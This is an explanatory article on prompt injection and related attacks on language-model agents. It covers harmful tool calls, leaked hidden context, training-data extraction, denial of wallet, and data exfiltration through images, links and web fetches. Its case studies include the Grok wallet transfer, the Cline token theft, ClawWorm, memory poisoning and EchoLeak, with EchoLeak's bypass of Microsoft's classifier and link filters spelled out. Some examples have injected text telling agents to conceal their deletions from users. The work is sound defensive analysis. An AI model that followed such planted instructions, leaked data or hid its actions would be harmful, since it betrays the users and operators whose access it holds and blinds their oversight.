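# What prompt attacks can do beyond producing bad text: harmful tool calls, leaked prompts, recovered training data and wasted tokens

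## What can a prompt attack do besides make a model say something bad?

A prompt attack is text that someone gives to a language model to make it act against the intentions of its operator (the company or developer running the application) or its user. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, which makes a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Prompt attacks can also do damage that has little to do with how objectionable the output is. They can make a model send an email or delete a file, expose instructions that the operator meant to keep hidden, recover passages of the model's training data, or run up a computing bill.

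### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The model computes how likely each possible token is to come next in a sequence. The software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The context window is all the text the model receives as input when it produces its next output. It usually begins with the operator's system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the model's job and limits and is not normally shown to users. The user's message comes after that, along with earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the application has looked up. The hidden context is the part of the window that users don't see, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved documents.

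On its own, a model only produces text. It affects the world through tool calls, which are structured output that the surrounding software executes as actions, such as sending an email or running a command. The developer lists the available tools in the context window. The model generates a tool's name and the details of the call, and the software carries out the call and adds the result to the window as more tokens. An agent is a model that runs in this loop until it finishes a task.

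The operator's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's web page therefore all reach the model in the same form. Developers label them with tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that these tags divide the stream into roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its replies and tool output), each with a degree of authority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions. But the tags are tokens too. No separate component enforces the ranking, and how strongly the tags steer the output depends on training.

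In SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Developers can reliably prevent this by writing the command in advance and passing the form's contents separately, so that the database engine never interprets those contents as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no equivalent, because a model only ever predicts the next token. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges has tricked into using them on their behalf.

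Ye and his co-authors tested how a model internally represents the source of a text. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations, using identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so that the classifiers could learn only from the tags. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. Passages written in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning" under the correct tags and 83% with all tags removed. They still scored 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, so style outweighed the label. This test used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the group found the same pattern in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the share that succeeded rose from 2% where the measured confusion about the text's source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

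Not every planted instruction works. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake user command in a web page, it succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it reached 26%. Training teaches models to resist familiar attacks but gives the operator no guarantee against unfamiliar ones. In that sense, a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

### Who writes the text, and who gets hurt

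Direct prompt injection is a prompt attack typed by the person using the model. For example, a customer tricks a shop's chatbot into promising a refund, and the shop bears the loss. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in content that the model reads for someone else, such as an email, a web page, a file or a tool result. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. The applicant never uses the recruiter's system, and the recruiter is both the user and the victim. With a jailbreak, the user typically writes the attack and gets what they wanted, and any harm falls on third parties and the developer's reputation.

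Published definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking differ. In *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, prompt injection overrides developer instructions, while a jailbreak can occur without any. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, distinguishes them by objective. Injection takes over the system's task, while jailbreaking gets past its safety training, and the two often combine. For judging damage, it is more useful to ask who wrote the text and who it harms, because the same words can be harmless in one channel and serious in another.

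Whether an attack works can also depend on how the prompt reaches the model. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, found that Microsoft's Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed known jailbreak prompts, but followed such prompts when they arrived in content it had retrieved. Bing Chat did not screen retrieved content for planted prompts as it screened what the user typed, though it did cut off some plainly forbidden answers partway through.

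### Four things to damage

A prompt attack can make a system take harmful actions. A hijacked agent may forward mail, change records or spend money with the permissions of whoever deployed it. Stealing private data also counts as a harmful action when the model uses a tool to find the data or to send it out, a transfer that security researchers call exfiltration. The possible damage depends on the model's tools, and David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them.

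A prompt attack can also target hidden context such as the system prompt, which may contain business rules, descriptions of internal tools and, in careless designs, passwords or access keys. Recovering the system prompt through the model's outputs is called prompt extraction.

Training data can leak because models memorise some of it. Developers train a model on a very large body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights end up storing some passages closely enough for the model to reproduce them. Training-data extraction means recovering these passages by querying the model.

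Finally, a prompt attack can waste computing resources. Every token a model generates takes processor time, including the reasoning tokens it produces while working towards an answer, which providers usually bill as output. An attacker who forces very long outputs or pointless tool use can slow a service for everyone. If the service keeps running and its owner pays for the useless work, the attack is called a denial of wallet.

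| Damage | Usual attacker | Access needed | Main victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions, including data theft through tools | Author of an email, page or file that the agent reads; sometimes the user | A way to get text into the context window of a model that has tools | The user or operator whose accounts the tools reach |
| Exposure of hidden context | The person using the model | The right to send messages and read the replies | The operator |
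| Recovery of training data | Anyone who can query the model | The right to query; no tools | People and rights holders whose text the model memorised |
| Wasted computation | The user, or the author of content that the model reads | The right to query, or a way to plant text | Whoever pays for the tokens; other users who wait |

Extracting training data requires very little of an attacker, since anyone can query a public chatbot and the memorised text is already in the weights. Harmful actions require more, because the model must have tools. If a chatbot has no tools, an injected instruction that would empty a mailbox through an email agent can only mislead the person reading the reply. An attacker with a single text box may still have several targets. *When AI Meets the Web*, a 2025 study of chatbot plugins, separately tests system prompt extraction, task hijacking and tool hijacking on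 11 commercial models.

### Three places a leak can come from

Suppose a chatbot prints a stranger's telephone number. The number may come from the weights, because it stood in the training text and the model memorised it. It may come from the context window, because the operator wrote it into the system prompt or the user had earlier pasted in a document containing it. Or it may come from a store that the model reached through a tool, such as a mailbox or a customer database. In that last case the number did pass through the context window on its way out, but a tool call had to fetch it first. (The model may also have made up a plausible number, and then nothing has leaked.)

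The distinction matters because fixing one kind of leak does not fix the other. Tighter database permissions won't remove a number from the model's weights, and an agent can still read a mailbox after the model is retrained without that number. Reports often don't specify where the leaked data came from. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, for example, describes sensitive information disclosure as typically happening when people accidentally enter personal data, financial data or credentials, which then surface in later interactions with users. This could result from any of three faults, each with a different party responsible: a developer trained on the conversations, the data were still in the context window, or the application saved the data and later retrieved them.

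### How research moved beyond jailbreaks

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an overview of how the attacks developed, cites posts from that September by Riley Goodside and Simon Willison about GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Two months later, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) divided the attack into two types by goal. Goal hijacking makes an application print text chosen by the attacker, and prompt leaking makes it print its own instructions. Perez and Ribeiro tried simple handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. The best hijacking set-up in their main comparison succeeded in 58.6% of attempts, and the best leaking attack in 23.6%.

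Two of those results suggest that offensive text is not the main problem. Attacks succeeded in 70.0% of attempts when the target string was harmless and 49.3% when it was violent, so a filter for objectionable words would have missed the most successful attacks. Text-davinci-002, the most capable model that Perez and Ribeiro tested, was also the easiest to hijack, while the weakest model was hijacked in only 13.8% of attempts. In all of their tests, though, the attacker was the user and the attack only produced text.

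In early 2023 Greshake and colleagues described attacks in which the attacker need not be the user and the harm can go beyond the text a model displays. They argued that once an application retrieves outside documents, processing untrusted text is comparable to running untrusted code. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection and sorted its consequences into six threats from conventional computer security: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. Loss of availability included slowing a model down by giving it time-consuming work.

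Their demonstrations covered much of the list. In a test application built on GPT-4, with access to email and an address book, a planted message got the model to forward it to the user's contacts, much as a computer worm spreads. In another, the model stored part of an injection in its long-term notes, and the injection took control of it again in a later session, after a reset. With Bing Chat, a planted prompt stated only a goal, and the chatbot worked out its own way to coax the user into giving his name. Results on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot were weaker, and the effect shrank considerably inside larger programs. The demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible but not how often they succeed, because the test applications used mock tools with prepared content and the group reported individual examples without success rates.

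Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) made the broadest case for looking beyond jailbreaks in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*. Research on adversarial inputs had concentrated on defeating safety training, and they asked whether anyone can confine a language model at all. They argue that when an application only returns text, the worst outcome is that a user obtains information they should not have, but once the model can take actions as an assistant or agent, the whole system may do anything that an input can coerce from the model. In their example, a malicious message makes an email assistant copy the entire inbox to the attacker and then delete the evidence.

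Geiping and colleagues built attacks for several goals besides jailbreaking, including extracting the context window, misdirecting users, denying service and controlling when the model stops. They used an optimisation program to search for strings of tokens that produced the desired output. One such string made Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, repeat system prompts that the search had never used. They put its success at 90.4%, which is the average overlap between the target text and the model's output over 50 trials, not the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attack worked. Another string lengthened the model's average reply from 128 tokens to 6,019.

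These figures are weak evidence about commercial systems because most come from that one small model, and the search needed access to the model's weights. The researchers point out that a stricter limit on reply length would have contained the long replies. Their list of goals also has no category for recovering memorised training text, since their extraction attacks target the context window and clues to how the developer trained the model. None of these weaknesses affects the argument about executive powers, which has become more pressing as the use of agents has grown. By January 2026, *The Promptware Kill Chain* was treating prompt injection as a multistep way of delivering malware.

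### Where the harms sit in OWASP's list

Security teams often meet these harms under the names that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation, gives them. In August 2026 OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking that gives a practitioner vote three times the weight of incident records. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists the entries in order:

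1. Prompt Injection
2. Sensitive Information Disclosure
3. Excessive Agency
4. Supply Chain
5. Data and Model Poisoning
6. Unbounded Consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden Context Exposure
9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses
10. Improper Output Handling

All four harms can begin with Prompt Injection, which is a means of causing damage. Harmful actions fall mainly under Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth place to third. That entry concerns systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than their job requires, and it covers damage from a model's mistakes as well as from attacks. Hidden Context Exposure, which OWASP renamed from System Prompt Leakage, closely matches the leaking of prompts. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* includes developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy information in this hidden context. Wasted computation belongs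 to Unbounded Consumption, although Infosecurity Magazine notes that the entry also includes stealing a model by copying it through mass querying.

Training-data extraction has no entry of its own. The closest is Sensitive Information Disclosure, which covers confidential data that escape through any unauthorised channel, whether from the model's weights, its context window or connected data stores. Two entries lower on the list cover more specific leaks. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers the search layer that supplies documents to a model. SC Media reports that one customer of a shared system may be able to infer what is in another's files through this layer. Improper Output Handling now also covers programs that automatically load web resources mentioned in a model's output, which Invicti identifies as a channel for exfiltration.

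## How does text that an agent reads turn into a harmful action?

An attacker's text usually enters an agent's context window as the result of one tool call, and the agent does the harm one or more calls later. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, queries the model again after every tool result until the model produces a message for the user. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then, according to Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026).

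The software runs each call with whatever access the user or operator has granted, so a command has the same access whether it came from the user's request or a stranger's web page. Codex runs its own shell commands in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover other providers' tools that users connect. Tool results also stay in the conversation. Codex sends the earlier messages and tool calls with each new request, so a planted passage that had no effect on the first request may still influence a later one.

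### An invoice assistant under attack

Suppose a small firm has an assistant with tools to read email, look up suppliers in the firm's records, change a supplier's bank details and make payments. An accounts clerk asks it to pay the invoices that arrived this week.

1. The clerk's request enters the context window after the system prompt and the tool descriptions. The window contains nothing from the attacker yet.
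2. The model calls the email tool, and the software adds three messages to the window. One comes from an attacker posing as the firm's paper merchant. The invoice looks normal, but beneath it is a passage, worded like a routine bookkeeping note, that directs the reader to update the merchant's bank account before paying. This is where the attacker gains influence. The software could respond to outside mail by withdrawing the tools that change records or move money. David C passes on a simple rule to this effect: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. The assistant could then only draft payments for the clerk to release.
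3. The model looks up the merchant. The firm's records confirm that the merchant is a real supplier, but they show a different account number. A program that compared the two numbers could hold the invoice until a person had examined it.
4. The model generates a call to change the bank details, and the software executes it with the clerk's permissions. This is the first harmful action. The firm could have prevented it by requiring someone to phone the supplier, on the number already on file, before any change took effect.
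5. The model generates three payments. If the payment tool checks each account against the supplier records, the fraudulent payment passes, because the previous step altered the record. A waiting period for recently changed accounts would still catch it.
6. The model reports that it has paid this week's invoices.

None of these checks requires the model to recognise the attack. Their order matters because a check that relies on the supplier records is useless once the agent has changed them. The checks would also catch an older fraud that might fool a human clerk too, in which the email gives a false account number but contains no instructions for an AI system.

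### Valid credentials, wrong purpose

The firm's bank receives a payment order from an authorised account, through the usual software, for a supplier the firm uses. The credentials are genuine, and the bank has no reason to refuse.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the same problem in a much simpler program. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. One user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

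Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for a particular file. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file, but it should have checked whether the user could. The invoice assistant similarly uses the clerk's authority to act on a request from someone who has none, and the access controls check only whether the clerk's account may change bank details. The log then records an authorised change by the clerk.

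Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and had none. The remedy works because programmers can write a compiler that specifies which authority it is using each time. But a language model receives the clerk's request and the attacker's note as one stream of tokens, so the software that executes the model's calls has to keep the clerk's authority separate from the attacker's.

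An attacker can also misuse an agent's authority without planting any text. Ana Maria Constantin reports in *AI agent security* (2026) that Manifold Security found such a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started certain built-in tasks in response to a click, without verifying that the user had made it. Another browser extension could therefore trigger a task that read the user's mail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high, rising to critical when the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

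### Excessive agency

How much damage an agent can do depends largely on decisions its developers made before any attack. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* names three usual causes.

Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools, or functions within a tool, that its job does not require. A developer may want an agent to read documents but install an extension that can also edit and delete them. Excessive permissions means that the accounts the tools use have more access than the job requires. An agent that only needs to read a database may connect with an account that can also change and delete records, or an agent that serves one user may log in with an account that can open everyone's files. Excessive autonomy means that the system carries out high-impact actions without independent approval, such as deleting a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

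OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming mail using an extension that can also send messages. A malicious email gets the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could stop the attack by choosing an extension that only reads mail, logging in with read-only access, or requiring the user to press "send". In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgment and the incident data agree more clearly on excessive agency than on any other risk.

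The invoice assistant has all three faults. It can change bank details even though it doesn't need to do so to pay invoices, its login allows payments to any account on file, and no person approves the change. Fixing these faults would not make it harmless, because an agent can also do harm with the powers it needs. This one has to be able to pay suppliers, so an attacker could still try to get it to pay a false invoice from an approved supplier or to pay a real one twice.

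### Payments

On 4 May 2026 an attacker took about 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, from a wallet assigned to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) puts the value at roughly $155,000 to $200,000. The attacker asked Grok to decode a message in Morse code, and Grok's public reply contained a plain-English order to send the tokens. The order was addressed to Bankrbot, an agent that makes cryptocurrency transactions on request. Bankrbot treated the reply as an instruction from the wallet's owner and made the transfer.

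Grok had done an ordinary translation, and the loss occurred because Bankrbot allowed Grok's public output to authorize spending. Bankrbot's developer said an earlier version had ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but a rewrite had dropped the block. The attacker returned about 80% of the funds, according to the developer. Some details remain uncertain because the original post has been deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) records that the attacker reportedly sent the wallet a membership token beforehand. In CryptoSlate's account, the attacker found the token already in the wallet, and it expanded what the wallet could transfer.

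Smaller payments can be harder to spot. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, examines a live website that posed as documentation for a Python software library. Hidden text and metadata presented a $3 licence fee as the normal way to fix an error, so an agent working on a coding task would see the payment as one more step. Zscaler's researchers built a test agent with browsing and payment tools, no spending limit and no real money, and ran it with 26 models. Four paid, two of them Llama models from Meta and two Gemini models from Google. The test covered only one site and one agent design. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the fee the site requested, so they do not show that the site had collected money from an agent.

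### Running code and altering records

Coding agents can often run any command that their user could type, so an attacker who controls one may not need a specialised tool. Cline makes an AI coding assistant, and its *Post-mortem* (2026) describes an agent, built on Claude, that the company set up in December 2025 to sort problem reports filed on its GitHub page. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands while it analysed one. Cline later called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

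The agent's permissions let it read the company's code but not change it. However, it shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with the system that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who used injected text to run code through the agent could replace files in the cache. The release system, which never read the injected text, would later load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the credentials for publishing software.

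Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to release a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. The release stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of 4,000 downloads, which may not mean 4,000 machines. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no theft of user data.

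Cline confirms that the token was stolen and explains how a prompt attack could have led to the theft, but the evidence that one did comes from outside the company. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the first step to a real problem report with a prompt injection in its title. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) also describes the injection and the altered cache as the reported route to the theft.

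The cache also shows how an agent can do damage by altering stored data. The changed files can cause harm even if nobody sees them, because another program relies on them, just as the payment tool relied on the altered supplier record in the invoice example. Deletion is more direct. In an example from UT Austin's teaching slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a user asks for a summary of new mail, and hidden text in an apparent delivery notice tells the agent to delete as many files as it can. A backup can undo that kind of damage, but not the disclosure of a secret. Payments fall somewhere in between, since the owner of a wallet usually depends on the recipient to return the money.

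### Instructions that outlast the session

Some assistants have a memory, a store of notes that the software adds to the context window in later sessions. If an attacker gets an instruction into that store, it can take effect days later, when the user is working on something else. An investigator who looks only at the later session will not find the email or website that the instruction came from. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the principle in 2023 with an injection that survived a reset.

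By February 2026 businesses were trying something similar for marketing. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in 14 industries, behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened an assistant with a prompt taken from the link. Besides requesting a summary, the prompt told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first in future. The prompt reached the model as a user message, although the user had not written it, so a defence that distrusts only web pages and tool results could miss it.

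These figures count attempts, not assistants that stored the instruction. The immediate harm is fairly mild, since a biased recommendation is only text, but it becomes more serious if the assistant can buy things. In the invoice example, a stored note that a certain account "has already been verified" could lead the agent to skip checking it in every later session.

### Spread from agent to agent

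An agent's output often becomes another agent's input, so OWASP lists a compromised agent as a possible source of prompt injection. In the transfer from Grok's wallet, the attack passed from one agent to another only once. A worm keeps spreading because each infected system passes a copy of the attack to the next.

To replicate itself, malicious text has to survive in the agent it infects, influence what that agent does and reach other agents. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a self-replicating attack on OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. OpenClaw suits a worm because it keeps its configuration between sessions, can run tools and sends messages across several platforms. By March 2026 it had more than 40,000 active instances. ClawWorm is a research demonstration and not an outbreak, but each feature it exploits has an ordinary use, since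 users want an agent that remembers its settings and answers messages without supervision.

### Why the user may not notice

Harmful actions are easiest to catch when they are unrelated to the task. If an agent asked to summarise a report suddenly opens a payment page, a person or a monitoring program has good reason to stop it. The site that Zscaler studied made the payment look like part of installing software, so it seemed to fit the task, and showed human visitors the same fee. In the invoice example, the clerk asked the assistant to pay the paper merchant, and only the account number is wrong.

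Asking the user to approve each action helps only if the user reads what they are approving. Permission prompts fail under fatigue, according to the UT Austin slides. A clerk who has approved 50 genuine payments may not compare the digits on the next one. Each step can also look harmless on its own, because an accounts assistant might read mail, look up a supplier and update a record on a normal day.

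Users can't rely on the agent's final message to reveal a harmful action. Each turn in Codex ends with a message to the user, but Bolin points out that the main output is often the changes the agent has made on the computer, and a short message leaves out most of them. The model also generates that message from a context window that still contains the attacker's text, so the attacker can influence the report as well as the action. In the UT Austin example, the hidden text includes an instruction never to mention the deletions. To find out what happened, the user needs a record of tool calls that the software keeps where the agent cannot edit it.

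### Attacks, mistakes and hostile environments

Agents also cause damage without an attacker. A model may invent a fact, misread an ambiguous request or choose the wrong tool. OWASP counts such errors and prompt injection as separate triggers of excessive agency, because the agent's powers make both dangerous. If the invoice assistant misreads a date and pays a bill twice, the firm loses money even though there was no prompt attack.

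In a case from August 2026, security researcher Johann Rehberger tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its "auto mode", where a classifier decides which of the agent's actions to allow. As Simon Willison recounts in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Rehberger got the agent to download and unpack an archive, then run a program that silently loaded a malicious file from it. Rehberger put the success rate at 80%. In a few runs the agent detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but the classifier blocked the command.

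Willison first presented this as a prompt injection. Three days later he added a reader's correction that the agent never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and called it "more of a confused environment attack". The agent was carrying out its task, and what it found in its environment made an ordinary step harmful.

In the invoice example, the equivalent would be an attacker who had already broken into the supplier records and changed the merchant's account number. The assistant would look up the merchant, find the false number and pay it, as the clerk had asked. The loss would be the same as in the email attack, but training the model to disregard instructions in email would not have prevented it. Willison agrees with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that an attacker may be interested in. Rehberger's advice includes restricting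 the agent's network access and keeping passwords and keys out of its reach.

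## How does a hijacked agent send private data to an attacker?

An attacker who wants an agent to delete files or change a bank account succeeds as soon as the tool call runs. Stealing data takes one more step, because the data has to reach somewhere the attacker can read it. If a hijacked assistant finds a password in a mailbox but shows it only to the mailbox's owner, the attacker never gets it.

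### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warns against combining three capabilities in one system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. Exposure to untrusted content means any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot to show why theft requires an agent to read untrusted input, have access to private data and be able to send that data out. A spam email contains an instruction to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. If Email-Bot processes mail only from trusted senders, the instruction never enters its context window. If it runs in a test environment with no sensitive data, it has nothing private to forward. If it can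 write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft, the data does not reach the attacker.

Tools that are safe alone can be dangerous together, so the capabilities have to be counted across the whole system. One tool can also supply all three. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official connector for AI agents, which could read public problem reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes containing that code. Meta counts the capabilities within a session, but an assistant with a memory can carry a planted instruction into the next session.

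Theft is possible when an agent has all three capabilities, but it is not guaranteed. Willison writes that an attacker can "easily trick" such an agent. However, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attempts on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows about fail because the model's safety training leads it to refuse. It also describes a 2025 email attack that worked in 50% of attempts with one particular user request, which is a high enough rate for an attacker who can send a second email.

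### Harm without theft

Many harmful actions require only untrusted content and a tool that changes something. The test agents that paid a fake licence fee on the website Zscaler studied did not need to read private data first. An agent can also delete files on a stranger's instruction without sending any data back to the stranger.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledges that his trifecta covers only data theft. He welcomes Meta's rule because it broadens the third capability to include any ability to "change state or communicate externally". The rule allows an unsupervised agent no more than two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally.

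In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, although it can do harm without any private data. Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as a sensitive system. The supplier records in the invoice example surely do, so Meta's rule would require supervision there. But Meta's own example of an acceptable combination is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites. If hijacked, that assistant could submit false or abusive material to other people's sites, even with no private data.

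OpenAI says an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For data theft, the sink is a way to transmit information, and there must also be private data to send. For other harms, the sink may be a tool that pays, deletes or publishes.

### Ways out

If an agent has a tool for sending email, posting messages or uploading files, the attacker's text can make the agent use it to send private data to the wrong recipient. Data can also leave as a side effect of another action. The invoice assistant has no tool for sending mail, for example, but a payment usually includes a reference line, which could carry private data to the payee.

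Automatically loaded images are a common way for an agent to leak data without a tool for sending it. Many chat interfaces let a model include an image in its reply by giving the image's web address. The user's browser requests the image as soon as the reply appears. If an injected instruction has led the model to put private data in the address, the request delivers that data to whoever runs the server. Johann Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft restricted image loading in Bing Chat that May, and OpenAI added its first protections to ChatGPT in December.

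Link previews can leak data in much the same way. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the messaging app fetches the page to show its title and a picture. If an agent posts a link whose address contains private data, that fetch sends the data out before the user clicks anything. Willison (2024) described this risk in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* and credited Rehberger with pointing out that apps posting to Slack can turn previews off. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* later found that OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. The agent's developer and the messaging company each control part of this channel.

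Stolen data can leave an agent by a different route from the one the attacker's text came in by. Willison describes many such cases in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* and *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. Security researchers devised all five attacks below.

| System | Where the attacker's text was | Data at risk | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notion 3.0, a workplace assistant | Hidden text in a PDF | Client names and revenue | A web search containing the data |
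| Cursor, a coding tool, with Supabase's database connector | A customer's support ticket | Access tokens | A new message in the same ticket |
| Cursor with the ticket system Jira | A support email that became a ticket | An access token | A web request |
| Salesforce's Agentforce | A web form for sales enquiries | Email addresses of potential customers | An automatically loaded image |
| Google's Antigravity, a coding tool | A web page posing as a technical guide | Code and cloud access keys | A visit by the agent's browser |

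In the Supabase case, the attacker had filed the ticket and could read replies to it, so any tool that could write to the ticket could send the attacker private data without contacting an outside website.

### Why a read-only web tool can send data

A hijacked agent can leak private data even through a "read-only" tool that just fetches web pages. To fetch a page, the tool must send the site an address, which can include text after the site's name, such as a search term, an account number or a line copied from an email. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request. An attacker who owns the site can then read the private data in those records.

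Before ChatGPT automatically fetches an address, OpenAI's software checks whether a separate web crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, has already seen that exact address on the public web. An address the model has just composed from a user's data should fail this check. When an address fails, ChatGPT looks for another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI checks the whole address rather than just the site because a trusted site may redirect a request to an untrusted one.

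This check limits how much data an agent can leak but does not prevent leaks, because the choice of which public page to visit also carries information. A choice among *n* addresses conveys at most log₂ *n* bits. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request can reveal about 5.2 bits, or one character. That is far too slow to copy a mailbox but may be enough to leak a name. In July 2026 Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had used a sequence of links to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude. Anthropic has since stopped its fetch tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

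The computer that sends the request also determines who can detect the theft. *ShadowLeak* was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes an email with white text telling the agent to find an employee's name and address and include them in a web request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the agent sent the request from the provider's side, so it might not appear in the logs of the user's browser or employer. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated controlled tests. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

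### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing one of its users. They named the attack EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their email, files and Teams chats. Outsiders cannot use an organisation's Copilot, but they can email its employees, and Copilot may retrieve those emails when it answers a question.

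*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's account of the attack. The email covered several topics that an employee might ask about, such as leave and staff training, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. When the employee asked a related question, the email entered the context window alongside internal material. It instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the context and put it in the address of an image. The employee's browser tried to load the image as soon as the answer appeared, and the request carried the information to the attacker's server.

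Microsoft had installed a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of sites from which the browser could load images. The researchers got past all three by wording the email as a note to its human recipient, using a form of link that the filter missed, and routing the request through an approved Microsoft service. They also had the model leave the email out of its answer so the employee would not see where the problem came from. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that the employee might at most have noticed what looked like a broken image.

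Security researchers call an attack like this "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link. The victim still had to ask Copilot something related to the email during ordinary use.

The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context window, including the conversation so far, the files and messages it had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and organisation. The exposure was serious but did not cover all of the company's data, because it depended on what the employee could open and what Copilot had retrieved for that conversation.

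Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores are based on an attack that requires no account and no action by the victim, and that causes a high loss of confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counts effects beyond the vulnerable component and a limited ability to alter data.

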